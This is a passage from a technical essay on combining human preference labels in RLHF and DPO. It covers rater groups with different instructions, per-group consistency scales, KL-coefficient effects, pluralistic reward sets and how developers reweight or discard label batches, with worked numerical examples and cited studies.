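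Comparing more responses doesn't solve the problem. Consider two populations of raters who never make mistakes.

| | Half the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, then B, then C | C, then B, then A |
| Population 2 | B, then A, then C | C, then A, then B |

In both populations, every comparison splits 50–50. But everyone's second choice is B in Population 1 and A in Population 2, so a developer looking for a compromise should choose B for Population 1 and A for Population 2.

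Linking several labels to the same rater can separate these cases. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in Population 1, but prefers C to B in Population 2. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of rater types under mild assumptions about how rewards depend on the features of responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that binary comparisons can't identify the types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The two claims rest on different assumptions, but a pair of comparisons and a ranking both record several judgements by the same person. In experiments by Pitis and colleagues, 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of one user.

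If the differences come from the instructions, it is much simpler to record which instructions each rater had. In the example, the full answer then beats the refusal 88.1% of the time in one group and 0.7% in the other, which gives log-odds of 2 and −5. A developer can also see which group is missing from a comparison and collect more labels from it. Keeping this record takes almost no effort, since the developer wrote the instructions.

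Separating the labels by instruction doesn't reveal differences between raters who had the same instructions. It also doesn't give the two groups' rewards a common unit, because log-odds of −5 could still reflect strong feelings or a high scale. Averaging the rewards therefore requires an assumption about how their units compare.

### Consistency is not authority

In a pooled fit, a group of raters who label consistently has more influence per label when responses are close in quality. This is reasonable if everyone is answering the same question. If they aren't, the fit gives more weight to whichever question is easier to answer consistently. For example, it is easier to judge whether a response refuses than whether its advice would help, so refusal can get more weight even if it isn't more important.

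Differences in what raters know can have the same effect. A confidently worded false answer may appeal to nearly everyone who can't check it, while specialists who see the error may disagree about how serious it is. Suppose specialists choose the correct answer 73% of the time and an equally large misinformed group chooses the false one 95% of the time. The correct answer then gets 39% of the pooled labels. Separate scales wouldn't correct this, as in the earlier example with one coding expert and two generalists.

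Anthropic's raters made errors of this kind. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. They found that the raters often preferred responses with broken web links. The raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. In one test, the resulting reward models gave a much higher score to a polished account of American presidential elections, which wrongly put the number of electors at 270, than to an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers, so the answers may have been unlike anything in the training data.

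### An expert or informed target

These errors are a good reason to let informed raters define the reward where a response can be right or wrong. A user who asks about a drug interaction presumably wants the answer they would choose if they knew the pharmacology. Most people who mistake a false answer for a true one still want the true one, so overruling their labels is consistent with their values.

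One objection is that experts have values too. A doctor may know the risks of a treatment better than a patient, but has no special authority on how much risk the patient should accept. Experts may also agree because they had the same training, which may have given them professional habits that users don't share.

Giving ordinary raters the facts before they choose can limit this problem. If their labels then move towards the experts' labels, the two groups probably had different information. Any remaining gap may reflect different values, which expertise alone doesn't settle. The informed raters' labels could then define the target, with expert labels used mainly on questions of fact. This doesn't work when the relevant knowledge takes years to acquire, and experts who choose which facts to present can still influence the result.

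### Equal weight for each group

A pooled dataset gives each group influence in proportion to its number of labels, and that number often depends on little more than the budget. Anthropic had almost three times as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness comparisons, but not because it considered helpfulness three times as important. Giving each group equal weight keeps differences in label counts from determining how much influence each group has.

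The weights are meaningful only if the rewards have comparable units. In the earlier example, we can rescale each group's rewards so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. This gives the following results.

| Weight on helpfulness / caution | Full answer | Answer with a warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 67% / 33% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

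With equal weights, the answer with a warning wins. The last row shows the main objection to this rule, which is that its fairness depends on how the groups are defined. If the developer had issued the helpfulness guidelines in two slightly different versions and counted them as two groups, caution would have had a third of the weight and the full answer would have won.

A reasonable reply is to weight the purposes that the instructions serve rather than the batches of labels, so that two versions of the helpfulness guidelines share one weight. If the groups represent users in different countries, weights based on population may be more appropriate. Rescaling is also a choice, because it assumes that each group cares equally about the difference between its best and worst response. A group that finds all three responses about equally good would get as much influence as one that considers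 the worst response dangerous.

Developers can also combine rewards by multiplying them instead of averaging them. The survey by Halpern and colleagues compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but the product of the two groups' rewards is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. A developer who wants to avoid leaving one group badly off may prefer the product, though it too requires rewards that can be compared between groups.

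### Keeping several reward functions

Every rule so far produces a single ranking. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues propose keeping several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if the functions that score A above B have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer A to B. If 30% of raters prefer the refusal, the functions that score it higher should have 30% of the weight.

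A developer can train a separate language model on each reward function. The system could then show several answers, let users choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. The method needs several ratings of each comparison but no record of who gave them. It isn't designed to recover the actual groups and can't do so, for the reasons given above.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they add reward models one at a time. They fit the first to the observed shares and each later one to the existing set's remaining error, adjusting the weights after every step.

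Tests of this approach used four datasets, one of which had scores from models instead of human ratings. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the preference shares better than any single deterministic reward, and the gains tapered off at about six. A deterministic reward is a weak baseline, though, because it always predicts 0% or 100%. If raters split 60–40, its squared error is at least 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the split exactly with a reward gap of 0.41. The problem with the Bradley–Terry model comes later, when training pushes the chatbot towards the response with the higher reward and the preferences of the other 40% are lost.

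The reward models also ranked new responses quite differently from one another, with rank correlations ranging from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref. Halpern and colleagues take this as evidence that the models capture distinct preferences. Low correlations could also come from models that fit noise, and calibration doesn't rule that out. If all raters choose at random on a comparison, a calibrated set will contain reward functions that strongly favor opposite responses. Asking the same raters the same questions again would show how much of the disagreement is stable enough to be worth representing.

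A more basic objection is that some views shouldn't be represented in proportion to their popularity. If 30% of raters believe a medical myth, a system that samples from the set of reward functions may repeat it in 30% of its answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest neutral answers or refusals for highly contested subjects, and prove that one can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population while losing little calibration. But because this test measures popularity rather than accuracy, it could remove reward functions that reflect the views of specialists who recognise the myth and keep those that reflect the views of people who believe it.

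## Using rater scales to train language models

If groups of raters differ only in how consistently they choose, a developer can train one reward model on all their labels and give each group its own scale. How these scales affect the language model depends on which group labelled which prompts and whether later training uses the size of the rewards or only their order.

### The reward-model loss

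For a label from group g, the loss is

−log σ(λ_g(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))),

where r_θ is the reward network and θ stands for its weights. Training adjusts θ and the logarithm of each group's scale together. The reference group's scale stays at 1. If calibration questions have already measured the scales, the developer can fix them all and train only the network.

The scales need their own learning rate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used learning rates of one to three millionths for its reward models. The Adam optimiser changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at two millionths a log-scale would move by only about 0.002 in 1,000 steps. If a group's true relative scale were 0.25, a log-scale of −1.39, its estimated scale would have fallen only from 1 to 0.998 after those steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, the log-scale could reach −1.39 in about 140 steps.

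Memorisation can also distort the scales. A large network trained several times on the same labels learns to reproduce even the mistaken ones, so a group whose labels it has memorised looks very consistent. To avoid this, one can train the network on most of the labels and update the scales using the rest. The scales will still include some of the network's errors. If it predicts poorly on one group's prompts, that group will look noisier than it is.

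After training the reward model, the developer drops the scales and uses r_θ alone. A scale describes how a group of raters responds to a reward gap, but training the language model requires the gap itself. New prompts also don't belong to any group. The scales still have an effect because they changed the rewards that the network learned. PEBS instead corrects the output of a finished reward model.

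### Assigning prompts to groups at random

Suppose careful raters with a scale of 2 label only code, and hasty raters with a scale of 0.5 label only casual conversation. The typical reward gap is 1 in both subjects. The network can tell code from conversation from the prompt alone, so it can fit the labels in two ways.

| | Equal gaps, different scales | Different gaps, equal scales |
|---|---|---|
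| Code: reward gap and scale | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Conversation: reward gap and scale | 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Predicted share choosing the better response, code | 88% | 88% |
| Predicted share choosing the better response, conversation | 62% | 62% |

Both explanations fit equally well, so the outcome would depend on incidental details, such as whether the network's rewards change faster than the rater scales do.

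Assigning each prompt to a random group solves the problem, because the prompt's text is then unrelated to which group labelled it. The network can't give larger rewards to the careful group's prompts, so the scales have to account for the difference in consistency. The groups don't need to label the same comparisons, although a shared batch gives extra protection against memorisation.

A developer can't assign prompts to raters fully at random when only some raters can judge a subject, but can still give every group a random sample of the prompts that all groups understand. This links the groups' scales on those prompts. The link may not hold in specialist fields, because specialists may be more consistent in their own field.

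The responses can also reveal which group of raters labelled them. According to Lambert, the preference data for Llama 2 arrived in 14 stages. If a developer changes the instructions between stages and also starts using responses from a newer model, the reward network may identify the later batches by their writing style. Setting aside some early comparisons for later groups to label would break this link. A developer can check for the link by training a classifier to predict the group from the prompt and responses. If the classifier does better than chance, the reward network could use the same information.

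### Reward size and the KL coefficient

The next stage of RLHF trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. Write π for the probabilities that the trained model gives to responses and π_ref for those of the starting model. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between them, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed. The best possible model is

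π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the same relation solved for the reward, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z.

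The reward enters the solution only through r/β, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β. If the starting model gives response A with probability 20% and response B with probability 80%, and the reward model prefers A, either change raises the probability of A in the solution.

| Reward gap in favour of A | KL coefficient | Probability of A after training |
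|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 65% |

The reward model ranks A above B in every row, but the trained model usually gives A only in the last two.

The choice of reference group also changes the size of the rewards. If the hasty group has a quarter of the careful group's scale, using it as the reference instead of the careful group divides all the rewards by four. The developer then needs a quarter of the KL coefficient to get the same language model. This is harmless if the developer tunes the coefficient anyway. *HelpSteer2-Preference* did so and ended up with values between 0.001 and 0.01.

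Tuning the KL coefficient can't correct a scale that affects the rewards of only some prompts. In the example with code and conversation, the equal-scale explanation gives a reward gap of 2 for code and 0.5 for conversation, when both should be 1. Training on these rewards with a KL coefficient of 1 is like training on the correct rewards with a coefficient of 0.5 for code and 2 for conversation. Whatever single coefficient the developer chooses, training will push the model four times as hard on code as on conversation.

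Some algorithms remove scale factors from the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and, in its usual form, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so doubling all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing. But GRPO can't correct rewards that put responses to the same prompt in the wrong order or get the relative sizes of the gaps between them wrong.

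### Group scales in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It uses the relation above, in which the reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. With a scale for each group, the loss is

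−log σ(λ_g β [h(y_w) − h(y_l)]), where h(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

The group's scale simply multiplies β for that group's labels.

In the next example, β is 0.1 and both groups compare responses with the same true reward gap. The last two rows give the difference h(y_w) − h(y_l) at which the model reproduces the group's choices.

| | Careful group | Hasty group |
|---|---|---|
| Relative scale | 1 | 0.25 |
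| Scale times β | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Share choosing the better response | 88% | 62% |
| Log-odds of that choice | 2 | 0.5 |
| Difference in h, with group scales | 20 | 20 |
| Difference in h, with one scale | 20 | 5 |

With group scales, both groups' labels lead to the same change in the language model. With one scale, the model changes only a quarter as much on the comparisons that the hasty group labelled.

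At the start of training, a hasty label pushes the model a quarter as hard as a careful one. But the push from a careful label fades faster, and once the difference in h exceeds about 23, the hasty label pushes harder. If each comparison has only one label, no other label counteracts a wrong one, so long training can move the model a long way on the least reliable labels. Early stopping is therefore especially important with low scales.

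*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the single parameter in ordinary DPO combines two quantities, because it equals the KL coefficient divided by the raters' noise spread. A value tuned for one pool of raters may therefore be wrong for another. If new raters have half the noise spread, keeping the same KL coefficient means doubling the DPO parameter, for example from 0.1 to 0.2. The labels can't separate the two quantities, but they can determine the groups' relative scales under the same conditions on overlap or random assignment as in a reward model.

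According to *MixDPO* (2026), existing methods typically use one fixed β for all training examples, whoever labelled them.

### When only the order of responses matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, since the same response scores highest under any increasing function of the true reward. A positive scale doesn't change the ranking, so their argument might imply that developers can ignore scales.

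The argument works for systems that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, since rewards of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as rewards of 0, 1 and 10. Sun and colleagues apply their claim to settings such as "sampling-based optimization" and "contextual bandits". In training with a KL penalty, however, the size of the rewards affects the result. If three responses are equally likely at the start and the KL coefficient is 1, the best one ends up with a probability of 67% under the first set of rewards and 99.98% under the second.

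Mixing groups of raters can also make the order wrong. The argument assumes that rater accuracy rises with the reward gap along the same curve for every comparison. In the earlier example where careful and hasty raters labelled different pairs, the labels were more accurate on the pair with the smaller gap, so the model wrongly ranked B above C.

As an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, Sun and colleagues propose a classifier that learns how likely each response is to win a comparison. It would produce the same error here because B won a larger share of its comparisons than C did.

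Random assignment restores the assumption. If a fraction w of the labels for every comparison comes from the careful group, the average accuracy at a reward gap of Δ is

w · σ(2Δ) + (1 − w) · σ(0.5Δ),

which rises with Δ. A developer who assigns prompts at random, has plenty of labels and only needs to pick the best of several responses can therefore do without group scales, provided that the groups agree on what they value. With fewer labels, the scales still help to extract more information from the careful group.

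### A scale for each label

The most striking training results with variable scales come from Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They set the scale separately for each label, using a language model's estimate D of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on an initial figure. The scale is

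λ = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply the scale falls around it. On CogBias, their larger dataset, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. An estimate of 0.3 then gives a scale of 0.95, while an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.05.

CogBias contains about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated the preference labels instead of using human raters, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train Mistral-7B with GRPO.

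| Model | Correct answers on CogBias |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed scale | about 1.7% |
| Trained with a scale for each label | 67.6% |

Fixed scales of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 all failed, and so did random scales. This makes sense because, when two responses start with equal rewards, each label pulls on the gap between them in proportion to its scale. With a fixed scale of any value, three biased labels outweigh one correct label. With scales of 0.05 for the biased labels and 0.95 for the correct one, the biased labels have a combined pull of only about 0.14, and the gap settles at about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer. When all scales are 1, it settles at about 1.1 in favour of the biased answer.

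A developer knows a rater's instruction group before the rater chooses, so the group's scale is the same whichever answer wins. Horter and colleagues' scale instead depends on the chosen answer, so the loss no longer corresponds to a model of how people choose. At a gap of 2.6, the loss assigns a probability of 92% to choosing the correct answer and 47% to choosing the biased one, which add up to 139% instead of 100%. The method is better understood as a way of discounting labels that a judge considers mistaken.

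One of Horter and colleagues' experiments supports this interpretation. On BRU, a set of 205 questions about eight biases, they set the scale from the question alone. The trained model answered 9.4% of the test questions correctly, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed scale. Setting the scale from the rater's chosen answer alone raised accuracy to 54.6%. The BRU test set had just 21 questions, but the difference was large.

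The gains also depended on how accurately the judge detected bias. For the 21 kinds of bias in CogBias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model improved on the fixed-scale version by more than 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most one point. An accurate judge could also be used to find labels to delete or reverse. Horter and colleagues didn't compare their method with these simpler ones, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the scale is the best use of the judge's judgments.

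### Strong preferences and careful raters

Some datasets record how strongly a rater prefers a response. A strong preference is evidence of a large reward gap, not of a consistent rater, so it doesn't justify a high scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared three ways to use strengths of 1, 2 or 3, written m below. The third column shows how strongly each loss pushes the rewards of two responses apart when m is 3 and their current gap Δ is 1. The last row adds the loss that results from treating strength as a scale.

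| Use of the strength | Loss | Pull on the gap | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | −log σ(Δ) | 0.27 | 91.5 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 0.88 | 91.5 |
| Weight on the loss | −m log σ(Δ) | 0.81 | 92.7 |
| Scale | −log σ(mΔ) | 0.14 | not tested |

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The loss weighted by preference strength is called "Scaled Bradley–Terry", a confusing name because the strength multiplies the loss and not the reward gap. Multiplying the reward gap by the strength would have nearly the opposite effect at this gap, pushing the two rewards apart less than ignoring the strength would. Wang and colleagues kept the weighted loss for the conventional reward models trained on their newer dataset.

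*SP^2DPO* (2026) does something similar to the last row. It uses a language model to score the gap between the responses in each pair, then converts the score into a β for that pair between 0.03 and 0.3. A score of 0.5, the middle of its range, gives a β of 0.165. Pairs with clearer differences therefore get a higher β, regardless of who labelled them. This may be useful in training, but the score is a judgement about the responses and doesn't measure how careful the raters were.

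HelpSteer2-Preference also shows that combining labels from different formats can lose information. Raters scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, but in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, the raters consistently preferred one response. A developer who converts scores into choices loses these preferences, and the researchers report that reward models trained on converted scores performed relatively poorly in early experiments.

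Giving each format its own loss worked better. A model trained to predict the helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on the choices reached 92.7. Training on the scores and then the choices gave 93.7. The gain is small for a test of 2,985 comparisons, but it suggests that instructions to score and to choose elicit partly different information, even from the same raters.

### Contested comparisons

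A group scale adjusts how predictable all of a group's choices are, but raters may agree on some comparisons and split on others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied such splits in MultiPref, which has four raters per comparison, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a comparison as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

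Raters disagreed mostly about taste or what the prompt meant. In a sample from each dataset, response length played a part in 38% of the contested comparisons from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could identify contested comparisons, for which a good model should predict a small gap between the two responses' rewards. They measured how often a contested comparison had a smaller predicted gap than one on which raters agreed, where 50% is chance. Bradley–Terry models scored between 44% and 49%. Training the MultiPref model on every rater's label instead of the majority label made it less confident overall. On comparisons where raters agreed, its average probability for the response it favoured fell from 79% to 67%. But it became no better at telling contested comparisons from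 the rest.

Models that predict a range of rewards for each response did better. One version predicts an average reward and a variance, which represents uncertainty about the response. It identified contested comparisons 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy in predicting individual choices. Another version, which predicts the distribution of scores from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These figures are still modest. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* extends the approach, using the share of raters who chose each response as the training label.

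A reward model's overconfidence about contested comparisons can greatly affect the language model trained with it. Suppose the KL coefficient is 0.1 and two responses are equally likely before training. If raters split 55–45, a correct reward model gives a reward gap of 0.2, and the trained language model will produce the more popular response 88% of the time. If the reward model wrongly predicts an 80–20 split, the gap is 1.4, and the language model will almost never produce the less popular response.

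Group scales won't resolve disagreements caused by different instructions, and they can hide the cause. If one group's instructions favour short answers and another's favour detail, a joint fit may give one group a low scale, as if its raters were careless.

### How developers merge batches

Developers commonly discard labels, especially from early batches. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of preference data probably never reach a final model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* discarded the 10% of comparisons on which raters disagreed most, along with the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero.

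The scale can help a developer decide whether to keep an old batch of labels. If the old raters' scale was half that of the current raters, each old label on a close comparison contains about a quarter as much information as a new one. Ten thousand such labels would be worth about 2,500 new ones, which may be too many to throw away. This applies only if the change in guidelines made raters more consistent without changing what they were supposed to value.

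Other methods reweight the labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models for a particular target dataset on weighted preference data from varied sources. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and weights their votes by it. A comparison counts less in DPO when the weighted votes split more evenly. If a rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses A and raters with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 choose B, the weighted vote is 45% to 55%, so the comparison gets little weight.

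Giving a doubtful comparison a low weight keeps the language model from learning a strong preference from it. But an even split among reliable raters is evidence that the two responses are about equally good. A choice model would use that evidence to keep their rewards close together, whereas a low weight mostly discards it.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts by measuring how well a label agrees with the model being trained, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the model gives A a 95% chance of winning and the rater chose B, the agreement is −0.9. Weights based on this measure could limit the damage from mistakes, but they could also remove the influence of a group given different instructions, because the model's predictions will often differ from that group's labels.

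*Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes the closest published method to a scale for each instruction group. It adds a learnable temperature for each group to a Bradley–Terry loss. The groups represent value perspectives, and a label that reflects several perspectives gets the average of their temperatures. But the reward also depends on the perspective, so a flexible network could absorb a group's temperature into its rewards, much as it could with code and conversation.

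None of the public model reports, datasets and training methods described here fits a separate scale for each instruction group or describes relabelling an old batch under new guidelines. Companies reveal little about how they process their labels, so some may do either privately. No public test has therefore measured whether group scales improve a finished language model. A fair test would train one model with group scales and one without, and compare them at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise, a change in the size of the rewards could be mistaken for an improvement in their quality.
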